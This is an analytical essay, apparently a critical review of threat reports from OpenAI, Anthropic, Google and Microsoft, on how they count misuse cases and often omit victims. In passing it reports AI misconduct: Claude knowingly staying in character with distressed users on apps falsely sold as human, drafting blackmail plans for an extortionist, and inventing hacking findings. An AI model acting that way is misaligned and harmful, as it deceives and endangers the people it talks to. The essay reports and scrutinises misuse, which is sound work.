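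The ratio probably also flatters ChatGPT, because one kind of use is much easier to recognise. A person who asks whether a text message is a scam has announced what they are doing. A scammer who wants a friendly message translated looks like anybody else, and OpenAI itself found that most of the scammers' requests were simple tasks such as translation. Let *d* be the share of scam uses that OpenAI recognises, and assume that it recognises every check. Then

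true ratio = published ratio × *d*

If OpenAI recognises only half of all scam uses, a published ratio of 3 scam-spotting uses to each scam use falls to 1.5. If it recognises a quarter, the ratio falls to 0.75, and ChatGPT helps to run scams more often than it helps to spot them. People outside the company cannot tell whether OpenAI has corrected for this, or whether its filters wrongly flag honest marketing as fraud, which would raise the true ratio.

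Even an accurate ratio would compare unequal things. A scammer can send one message to many phones, while a check helps one person at most and may not change anything if that person was already suspicious or had already paid. In a case from June 2025, scammers texted what seemed to be a random set of British numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI wrote that it had seen ChatGPT correctly identify every scam operation in the report, but it did not report how often ChatGPT told someone that a fraudulent offer looked fine. Its only example is a screenshot from one of its investigators, who had pasted in a message as a test.

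The estimate supports the conclusion that a very large number of people ask ChatGPT about suspicious messages, but it can't show that ChatGPT prevents more losses than it causes. To show that, OpenAI would need to follow a sample of both kinds of conversation and find out who lost money.

### Harms that never become case studies

In June 2025 OpenAI listed the abuses it wanted to prevent, including influence operations, child exploitation, scams, spam and hacking. Of those five, only child exploitation has no case study, though OpenAI has made many reports about it to the CyberTipline. OpenAI also left it out of a similar list in its October 2025 report.

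The reports also leave out other banned uses. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 says in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that OpenAI's help centre lists sexual content, violence and fraud as examples of policy breaches that can get an account closed. Of these, only fraud has its own case studies in the reports, and no case is about users in crisis.

Sexual abuse appears in the series only as part of a political case. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese influence operation that posted a video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators added hundreds of comments to make the public seem shocked. OpenAI assessed the operation by its followers, likes and views, and did not discuss how the video affected Baloch. If a former partner had done the same to a woman with no public role, the case would not have fit any heading in these reports.

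OpenAI has not explained the gaps. Privacy may account for some of them, since a case study about one abused person could expose that person again. But the company has shown it can redact names, and it could describe a pattern of abuse without describing anyone in particular.

### Why OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's simplest explanation for publishing, in its February 2026 report, is that it shares its findings so that industry and "wider society" can better identify and avoid threats. That purpose suits scams, because a person who recognises the pattern can refuse to pay, but it suits state surveillance less well. One user, whom OpenAI thought was probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal to match Uyghurs' travel bookings against police records. A Uyghur traveller who knows about the proposal can do little to avoid being tracked.

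OpenAI's October 2025 report adds a political purpose, which is to build "democratic AI" shaped by principles "America has always stood for" and to stop authoritarian regimes from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. OpenAI said this language came from its submission to the White House on the US AI Action Plan. A company that wants favourable rules from Washington can benefit from presenting itself as a defence against China. The report has a section on users linked to the Chinese state but none on users linked to any other government.

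The cases could still be true, and OpenAI was careful not to generalize too much from them. It described the Chinese section as a limited snapshot of individual users, based on "a selection of our disruptions."

OpenAI's impact ratings also suggest that it doesn't publish only flattering cases. In 2025 it rated eight operations and put seven of them at Category 2 or below, as one would expect from a company keen to show that it catches offenders early. In 2026 it published two at Category 4 and then, as Bot Mutiny noted, its first at Category 5. In the October 2026 cases, the operatives boasted in their own reports that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI has also publicly corrected its rating of a Russian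 operation called "Stop News", lowering it from Category 3 to Category 2 after outside researchers, including a French government agency, showed that the operation's partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

OpenAI's choice of which numbers to publish is harder to defend. In November 2026 it published a post about distillation. OpenAI closes thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week in coordinated distillation networks, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). None of OpenAI's scam case studies includes the number of accounts it closed for defrauding people.

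## Anthropic's reports on hacking, surveillance and fraud

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Ten of its 42 cases are surveillance operations and one is a scam, whereas OpenAI's series has one surveillance case and five scams among its 31.

### Forty-two cases

As with OpenAI's reports, each heading counts as one case. Anthropic put two studies of toxins under one heading and two Chinese AI companies under another, and counting each separately would give 44 cases. The table has two new entries, "general public", which covers both populations under surveillance and audiences for propaganda, and "nobody yet", which covers projects that had not reached a victim.

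| Harm area | Cases | Attributed country | Main victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | China 4, Iran 4, Mali 1, several countries 1 | Civil society 4, general public 4, state bodies 1, mixed 1 |
| Influence operations | 9 | Russia 2, Iran 1, Bangladesh 1, France 1, Kenya 1, Turkey 1, United Arab Emirates 1, none 1 | General public 8, mixed 1 |
| Hacking | 6 | China 1, Russia 1, none 4 | Companies 2, state bodies 1, consumers 1, civil society 1, mixed 1 |
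| Conventional weapons | 6 | China 3, Russia 2, Yemen 1 | Nobody yet 6 |
| Distillation | 6 | China 6 | The developer 6 |
| Biological misuse | 4 | Withheld 4 | Nobody yet 4 |
| Scams | 1 | China 1 | Defrauded consumers 1 |
| **All** | **42** | **China 15, Russia 5, Iran 5, seven others 1 each, several 1, none or withheld 9** | **General public 12, nobody yet 10, the developer 6, civil society 5, state bodies 2, companies 2, consumers 2, mixed 3** |

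Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, the civil-society hacking case involved a lone French speaker who broke into European political parties, news outlets and think tanks.

Civil society is the main victim in five cases. In at least nine others, the offenders attacked, profiled, smeared or impersonated activists, journalists, minorities or non-profit groups. Together these cases make up a third of the total, almost the same share as in OpenAI's reports.

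China, Russia and Iran account for 25 of the 33 cases attributed to a country, which is also close to OpenAI's proportion. But Anthropic's report contains some evidence against the theory drawn from security firms, which predicts few cases about friendly governments. Anthropic linked one operation "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close security partner of the United States. The operator impersonated a real Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic also named a surveillance vendor that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean. No case has the US government as the offender.

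In one influence operation, members of a network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and hold political conversations in his name. Some of the people Claude spoke to were in Iran, and the network kept psychological profiles of dozens of people there. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a scale that does not measure the danger to anyone in Iran who confided in the impostor.

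### Uyghurs in Syria

An operator working in Chinese used Claude to build profiles from conversations copied in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. According to Anthropic, the operator was looking for people who might be vulnerable to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator also singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' homeland in China. Anthropic noted that using those relatives as leverage would require help from China's domestic security services.

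The armed targets were Uyghurs who had recently joined the new Syrian army and whom China regards as terrorists. The operator contacted people thought to have access to their units and offered them money for information. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and gave advice during the conversations. The recipients had little chance of noticing that the sender was a foreigner.

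The operation targeted civilians as well as soldiers, so it counts as a case about civil society rather than ordinary espionage against a foreign army. The operator located Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned a campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, particularly those at the *Uyghur Post*, using bot networks and mass complaints to online platforms.

Claude declined several requests, including one for covert interrogation. Anthropic banned the accounts and now tracks the operator's digital traces. It did not report how many people the operator approached, whether anyone took the money, or what happened to anyone's relatives. Anthropic probably couldn't find out most of this from a Claude account. It assessed, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer.

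### Everyone with a phone in Mali

Anthropic traced another account to a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who worked with Mali's state intelligence service. The consultant used Claude as the main engineer for Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the check for one removed from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

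The platform's features would defeat precautions that a journalist or an opposition organiser might take. The system can recognise people by voice after they buy a new SIM card, and it flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN. It also infers secret meetings and keeps data indefinitely. Anthropic noted that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society, but it did not connect any of those abductions to Lakana 360. The figure of 25 million SIM cards is not a count of victims, since many people own more than one card and the service will have looked up only some of them.

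Banning the consultant stopped further design work, but the platform was already running on local machines with local models. The publication may therefore help Malians more than the ban does. They now know the system's name, which agency it was built for and that its court-order check is off by default, so a lawyer or reporter there can ask specific questions about it.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits the Chinese cases, in which officials and contractors watched Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners, Hong Kong democrats and people who petition the government. It seems less true of Mali, because once a single consultant can build a system that covers every phone in the country, the government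 doesn't have to decide in advance whom to watch.

Anthropic's accounts of the Uyghur and Malian cases don't mention warning the people at risk. The September report describes Anthropic contacting victims only once, after breaches by affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data mostly from companies. When an Iranian operator used Claude to track American warships, Anthropic shared intelligence with government authorities. For the surveillance cases, it said only that it shared information with industry partners and authorities "as appropriate". It may also have sent private warnings. Warning someone in Bamako could be as risky as warning a dissident inside China, but journalists in exile would presumably be safer to warn.

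### How the fraud cases describe victims

In its one scam case, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters played by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The apps targeted users in the United States, who bought in-app coins to keep the conversations going. About three in four of the profiles users saw were AI characters. The rest belonged to gig workers whom the studio paid to make video calls and make users less suspicious.

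Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 for each person. Some users told the characters about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic was frank to publish this, and it goes against the prediction that developers will be slow to disclose what their models did to people in conversation. But Anthropic didn't say how much the users spent, and it didn't mention refunds or any attempt to tell them who they had been talking to. It did publish the names of ten of the apps, which an ordinary user can recognise far more easily than a server address.

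The four fraud cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) have even less about victims. Each has a passage headed "Impact" that deals mainly with what AI did for the criminals. The case about a shop for stolen credit cards doesn't include the number of cards. The case about a romance-scam bot includes the number of people who used the bot, more than 10,000 a month, but not the number they deceived. In the last case, about a service selling synthetic identities, the description of methods and impact repeats the credit-card text word for word, evidently by mistake, so readers can't learn what the service did or whom it harmed.

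In the same document, Anthropic counted the organisations that one extortionist attacked, but not the individuals affected. It reported at least 17 organisations attacked in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, with ransom demands of between $75,000 and $500,000. The extortionist also took thousands of records about individuals, and Claude drew up plans that included blackmailing some of those people directly.

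This may be partly because a hacker's account usually contains the names of the organisations attacked, while someone can use Claude to build a tool for scammers without leaving any trace of the people they target. Anthropic could count the daters because Claude was talking to them directly. Even so, Anthropic could have stated in the other cases that the number of victims was unknown.

### What typical misuse might look like

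Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse", but a larger sample partly shows what typical misuse looks like for hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts drawn from a year of bans. They recorded 13,873 instances of malicious activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Most of these accounts were used to prepare attacks. Malware development was the most common use, found in 560 of the 832 accounts, and only 54 accounts were used to move between machines inside a network that had already been breached. By contrast, in five of the six hacking cases in September's report, intruders had already broken in and taken data. The two measures differ, because an intruder can steal data without moving between machines, but the comparison supports Anthropic's warning. The published cases are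 mostly attacks that succeeded and therefore have victims to describe.

The 832 accounts are not a representative sample either. Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger number of investigated and banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify what each had done. That probably favours more active attackers over people who tried something once. The sample excludes attackers Anthropic never noticed and anyone banned for something other than cyber misuse, so it can't be used to estimate how common fraud or child abuse is. Because Guru and colleagues classified methods, their results don't show who the victims were.

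Their risk score also needs careful reading. Security analysts traditionally multiply:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

When risk is calculated by multiplying factors, it is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues instead add three scores, for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim might score 30, 30 and 0, which gives a total of 60 rather than a product of zero. Addition makes sense for a company that wants to catch attackers early. But because scores can be high without any known victims, the number of people harmed may not have risen when the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

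Some readers mistook this sample for all banned accounts. *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) treats the 560 malware developers as two-thirds of all accounts banned for policy violations, but they are two-thirds of a group that Anthropic selected for cyber misuse. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 alone.

On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) put the figure for January to June 2026 at 11.4 million, more than 16 times the earlier one. The increase doesn't measure growth in misuse, because the earlier page defined bans as a response to breaches of the usage policy, whereas the later one also lists breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. A large share of the 11.4 million could therefore be accounts run by resellers to get around the country rules. Anthropic doesn't break the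 total down by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the banned accounts belonged to scammers. It also overturned 42,000 bans in the same period, roughly one for every ten appeals.

The biological section of the September report comes closer to giving a useful denominator. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The published cases are a worrying minority, but Anthropic did not claim that even these scientists meant harm, and two of the five studies had largely therapeutic aims. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names and countries to protect them. It used the cases to argue that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for vetted users, which is also a decision about its own products.

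News coverage narrowed the selection further. Reuters's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) opened with attempts "to develop biological weapons", a stronger claim than Anthropic had made about the scientists' intentions. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) quoted the warning about typical misuse but concentrated on hacking and distillation. Neither that article nor the one in The Next Web described the dating apps or the Uyghurs in Syria.

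### The dispute over the November 2025 disclosure

Anthropic's most contested publication, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, named none of the targets and wrote that it had notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

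Security researchers objected that they could check almost none of this. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and described methods that existing tools already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that defenders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often it failed or how often people had to step in. SC Media added that Anthropic hadn't shown how it attributed the campaign to China and had published the report about two months after detecting the campaign, though it acknowledged that there could be good reasons for the delay.

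Some news coverage also overstated the number of victims. CyberScoop opened its article by saying the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had given that figure for the number targeted.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to release them publicly. He also told CyberScoop that people had done the hardest part, building the system that directed Claude, and had reviewed Claude's work along the way. Private sharing is a reasonable way to protect large organisations without telling the attackers what investigators know. It doesn't help small targets outside those agreements, and it can't settle whether the public account is accurate.

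Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went further and accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported in *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released open models. The November report doesn't call for restrictions on them, and it includes the awkward detail that Claude sometimes invented its findings, such as passwords that didn't work. But it ends by arguing that the abilities the hackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence, so the story could still help Anthropic sell Claude.

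The September 2026 report addresses much of Beaumont's criticism. Anthropic published indicators for every hacking case but one of the six, which involved a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two students. Outsiders can also compare some of the report's findings with independent work. In July, Microsoft had described the Russian group's attacks on hotel guests, and a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

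These tables cover newer cases, however, and don't make the November campaign easier to verify. Guru and colleagues later added that the group behind that campaign used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers they rated medium risk. This supports Anthropic's view that the attack was novel because of how the group automated it, but leaves Easterly's questions about failures and human help largely unanswered. The tables also cover victim groups unevenly, with one for the Uyghur case but none for the Malian case.

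### Child abuse, intimate images and stalking

The reports from August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026 include no cases of child sexual abuse, intimate-image abuse or stalking by a private person. Children appear in the September 2026 report only because hackers stole data about them. The closest case to stalking is that of the hacker who attacked European parties and built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people tied to a political movement. Anthropic called it "a mass attack on privacy", but the motive was political.

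Child abuse does appear on the transparency page, where Anthropic lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads to known abuse images, 2,018 came from software that recognises new ones, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or other dangers to a child. These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254 on the page. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also mentions action against web links to abuse material.

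The transparency page has no count for intimate-image abuse or stalking. For users at risk of suicide, it links to a protocol but gives no numbers. Intimate-image abuse is plausibly missing because Claude does not generate pictures, as Anthropic noted in a case about fake news in Bangladesh. The absence of stalking is harder to explain, because Anthropic's ban on surveillance and profiling without consent applies to former partners as well as police, yet its surveillance section is about state-aligned groups, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors.

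## Google's and Microsoft's reports, written by security businesses

Google and Microsoft sell security services as well as AI models, which gives them evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack. A company that has been hacked may hire Mandiant, an investigation firm that Google bought in 2022. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which writes Google's reports on AI misuse, can then learn about the attack from the victim's side. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases, activity in Gemini (Google's model) and the group's own research.

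Investigators inside a victim's network can find evidence that isn't in the offender's chatbot account. In Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant reported that some intruders had stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. The group also tracks misuse of other companies' models. In June 2025 it identified Russian government-backed hackers attacking Ukraine with malware that relied on Alibaba's model Qwen. Alibaba has no threat reports on record, so the public depends on outsiders to learn of cases like this.

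Google is therefore well placed to describe who gets hurt. Yet its reports contain less about victims than OpenAI's or Anthropic's do.

### Thirty-six cases

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) began the series in November 2025, and further editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. The table covers the first three editions, including the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Each hacking group, malicious program or attack that Google discussed individually counts as one case per edition. The count leaves out distillation, in which Google itself is the target, and general passages about propaganda and criminal marketplaces.

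A victim counts as described if Google gave at least the country, industry or occupation of the people or organisations targeted. Phrases such as "high-value target" don't count.

| Edition | Cases | Victim named | Victim described | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| February 2026 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| May 2026 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| **All** | **36** | **1** | **12** | **23** |

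The only case with named victims involves TeamPCP, a criminal group that tampered with several popular software projects in early 2026 and publicly claimed responsibility. Google named the projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. It did not name the organisations that lost passwords and cloud keys as a result, although Mandiant had worked on "numerous" such cases.

Three of the 23 cases with no victim named or described probably had no victim, because the malware was still experimental. The layout of the reports helps explain the other 20. Google arranges much of its material by stage of attack, from researching a target to stealing data, and then by hacking group, usually with the country behind the group. A typical entry lists what the group used Gemini for and ends with Google disabling the group's accounts. This format has no fixed place for the victim, whereas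 OpenAI's has a heading for impact.

Google linked 21 of the 36 cases to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and none to any other government. It called another case pro-Russian. Google mentioned Saudi Arabia, an American partner, only in a sentence about political satire and propaganda that it repeated almost unchanged from February to May.

Three of Google's 36 cases (8%) involve activists, journalists, minorities or non-profit groups. A pro-Russian campaign imitated real journalists' voices, a Chinese group collected information on separatist organisations, and Iranian hackers posed as staff of prominent think tanks. The share is about a third for OpenAI and Anthropic and 13% for cybersecurity firms' reports, which fits the prediction that Google would write more like a security firm than other AI developers do. But part of the gap comes from subject matter, because Google's cases are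 mostly about hacking, and only one of OpenAI's five hacking cases mentions civil society.

Google described one of the Iranian cases in much less detail than Anthropic gave a similar case in Mali. In 2025 the hacking group APT42 tried to use Gemini to build a tool that would search sensitive personal data to match phone numbers to their owners, track a person's travel and list people with something in common. Anthropic devoted a long case study to the Malian system, naming the agency it was built for and the safeguard its builder had removed. Google described APT42's tool in a short paragraph and disabled the accounts. It did not identify whose data the group held or establish whether the tool ever worked, so an Iranian exile reading the report could not tell whether they were at risk.

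News coverage of the two later editions suggests that little has changed. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) went through the September edition largely group by group. The most clearly described victims were academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. The article also reported that TeamPCP had planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, a figure that measures the attackers' speed rather than anyone's losses.

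In November Google found a server that held an automated hacking system and data stolen from its victims, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). The operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked, although the stolen data might have helped Google estimate the number.

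### The exploit that criminals never got to use

Google's best-known finding about AI misuse, reported in May 2026, is that criminals had a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It was the first such exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google alerted the software's maker and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

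Google described the software as a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web page. It did not name the tool or its maker, estimate how many organisations used it, or explain what the criminals meant to do once they got in. It gave much more space to the flaw and to the signs of AI in the code.

It makes sense to withhold the name of vulnerable software until its users have had time to install a fix, because publicity could attract other criminals to the same flaw. But this also meant that a school or clinic running the tool couldn't learn from the report that it needed an update. A rough estimate of the number of users would still hardly have identified the tool, and it would have given readers some idea of the harm Google had averted.

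SiliconANGLE later described the case as "confirmed", a stronger claim about AI's role than Google had made. Google had expressed high confidence that AI was involved, but it had inferred this from the structure and content of the code. It also wrote that it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini.

That last detail made the finding easier to publish, because Google could present itself purely as the company that caught the criminals. But Google also disclosed that three of the malicious programs in the first three editions relied on Gemini while they ran.

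### Reports that also sell security

Google invites readers of all five editions to request a demonstration of Google Threat Intelligence, a commercial service. On the day it published the November 2026 edition, Google also published a shorter post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promoted a product called Google AI Threat Defense alongside the findings. Matthews reported a warning from John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, that security teams would need to make greater use of automated defences. Google sells such defences, though Hultquist may well be right.

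Google also takes its findings directly to likely buyers. Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, presented the November 2025 results in a newsletter piece for security chiefs, *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*. Google put the indicators of compromise for the February 2026 edition in a free collection open only to registered users.

These commercial ties affect which losses Google measures, though they don't make the findings false. The clearest figures in Matthews's account of the November edition concern businesses whose cloud accounts criminals had hijacked to run AI systems. Some faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. A cloud provider can see these losses on its customers' bills, which probably explains why there are figures for them and none for the French websites.

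Google says its threat group counters threats to its parent company, Alphabet, and to "our users, and our customers". Those users and customers make up a large share of the world's population, but the description covers them only in their dealings with Google.

### Whether defenders need to know about victims

The best defence of Google's approach starts from its statement in the February edition that it "aims to arm defenders". A hospital's security staff need to recognise an attack when it reaches them, and another hospital's name won't help them do that. Naming victims can also hurt them, and companies might stop calling Mandiant if they expected Google to write about their break-ins.

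Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report because it had no indicators of compromise, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026).

This explains why Google's reports devote so much space to methods, but not why they include so little about victims. Defenders have limited time and need to know which groups are likely to attack them. A Ukrainian arms maker and a Brazilian school face different attackers, and even knowing just a victim's country or industry helps defenders decide what to prepare for. Google identified victims at least by country or industry in only 13 of the 36 cases.

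A report can include both technical detail and information about victims. In the same digest, Check Point Research described how a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies, a case for which investigators had recovered a forensic record. Mandiant could often publish the number of victims, their industry and their region without identifying a client, except when an industry is so small that these details would reveal the client.

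People without security staff have different needs, and Google can sometimes protect them without explaining anything. In May 2026, it described a malicious Android program that used Gemini to operate a victim's phone, and noted that the phone's built-in protection already blocked known versions. That protection is more useful to an ordinary phone owner than any list of methods.

The argument about defenders doesn't apply when somebody makes a sexual image of a person without breaking into anything that person owns, because there is no network to protect and no security team to inform. None of the 36 cases concerns this kind of harm, and at Microsoft it became public through a lawsuit.

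### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft's early reporting on AI misuse had much the same form as Google's. In February 2024, when it and OpenAI made their first joint disclosure, Microsoft described five hacking groups one by one, linking them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The few identifiable targets included prominent feminists, whom an Iranian group had tried to lure to a website it controlled. Microsoft's security business has since published other accounts of hacking, including one in July 2026 about attacks on hotel guests.

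In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to get into accounts for its AI services and then selling access to others, with instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft called the network Storm-2139. It did not specify the content in its first public announcement, in January 2025. In February, it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and disclosed that the content included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

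Microsoft had a practical reason to go to court, because the network was getting in through legitimate customers' accounts and banning its members' own accounts wouldn't be enough to stop it. Unlike a threat report, a lawsuit could allow Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on and help it find out who the members were.

Microsoft also had its own legal claim, and sued over unauthorised access to its computers and related wrongs, including copyright and trademark infringement. Legally, the injured parties were Microsoft and the customers whose credentials the network had stolen, and the celebrities were not plaintiffs. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names, the images and the instructions for making them out of its public filings. This spared the celebrities further exposure, but Microsoft's February announcement did not give even a rough number of people depicted.

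The images therefore became public knowledge largely because the people who made them had also stolen something from Microsoft. If a man had used his own paid account to make the same kind of picture of a former partner, he would have broken Microsoft's rules, but without stolen credentials Microsoft would have had much less to sue over. It could have closed his account without anyone outside the company hearing about it, perhaps even his former partner.

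Microsoft still deserves some credit for mentioning the sexual images, since it could have sued over the stolen access alone. The case also shows that a report of stolen AI access may involve more than financial loss. In November 2026, Google also described criminals who stole access to paid AI services and sold it to other users. The hijacked businesses' bills show their losses, but not what the buyers used the access for or whether they harmed anyone else.

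## Reports in which the developer is the target

Microsoft's lawsuit was mainly about its own losses. Developers also publish threat reports about attacks on themselves. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes two influence operations from China, one against American data centres and one linked to accounts that spread false stories about ChatGPT.

### Two campaigns with almost no audience

OpenAI named the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked ChatGPT in simplified Chinese for comments and comic strips claiming that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They drew some of the material from genuine reporting in a regional American newspaper, and posted the comments and comics on X while posing as Americans. OpenAI judged that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

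In the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators made cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. They told ChatGPT to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the operators worked for.

The attack on OpenAI came from another set of X accounts, which began claiming in late 2025 that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI called this "entirely false" but published no evidence against it. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT, so the attack involved no known misuse of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had to link the accounts to the second campaign by their behaviour on X. They repeatedly amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the two sets were "likely"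 one network.

At the end of the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI rated the activity Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. Most of the posts it found had little or no engagement, and it saw no sign that prominent real accounts had repeated the story about stolen data. OpenAI gave the data-centre campaign no separate rating, and noted only in the introduction and conclusion that it had found no meaningful spread and little genuine engagement. It left those findings out when it republished the case as a separate web page, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), so someone who reads only that page will not learn that the Chinese accounts' attacks on data centres had little reach. OpenAI did not give the number of accounts, posts or views for either campaign.

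OpenAI argued that the operations mattered because they revealed the operators' intentions. It thought the operators were testing arguments against AI infrastructure, which it described as a foundation of American technological leadership. It compared the operations to attacks in 2022, when fake accounts targeted Lynas, a rare earths company planning a plant in Texas, and later two of its North American competitors. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant had both concluded that those attacks were meant to hurt rivals to China's dominance in rare earths. China had made rare earths a national priority in 2021, and in late 2025 its leaders gave AI a similar place in their plans.

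The parallel makes it more plausible that someone deliberately targeted OpenAI, and an early warning can be useful even when an operation fails. But OpenAI's argument would justify publishing a report on almost any failed operation, and it isn't evidence of how much these operators cared about data centres. The second group also produced bulk comments attacking Israel and repeating antisemitic tropes.

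Figures that X published in August give a rough indication of scale. X reported a network of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate over AI and energy. Their share of the posts may be different.

### The dissidents in the same case

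The data-centre operators also targeted Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". They asked ChatGPT for information about him and for insults to send to his team's X account. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The operators tried to harass other commentators too, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi. The "Tech and Tariffs" operators also harassed dissidents, and asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave them general advice about storing data but none about collecting it.

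By a rough count, OpenAI wrote about 110 words on the harassment of Li and the other named commentators, and more than 500 on the false claims about ChatGPT and why they should cause concern. Neither the report's title nor the summary at the top of the separate web page mentions the dissidents.

Some of this difference is reasonable, because explaining how two networks are connected takes more words than reporting that ChatGPT refused a request, and OpenAI had written at length in February about the harassment of Chinese dissidents. However, it didn't disclose whether the operators posted any insults they had written elsewhere, or whether Li and the others had noticed. Li had now appeared in two consecutive reports as a target of operators who apparently worked for different employers. OpenAI gave one sentence to this, which is probably the most important finding in the case for a reader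 worried about the safety of exiles.

### A local dispute and a foreign state

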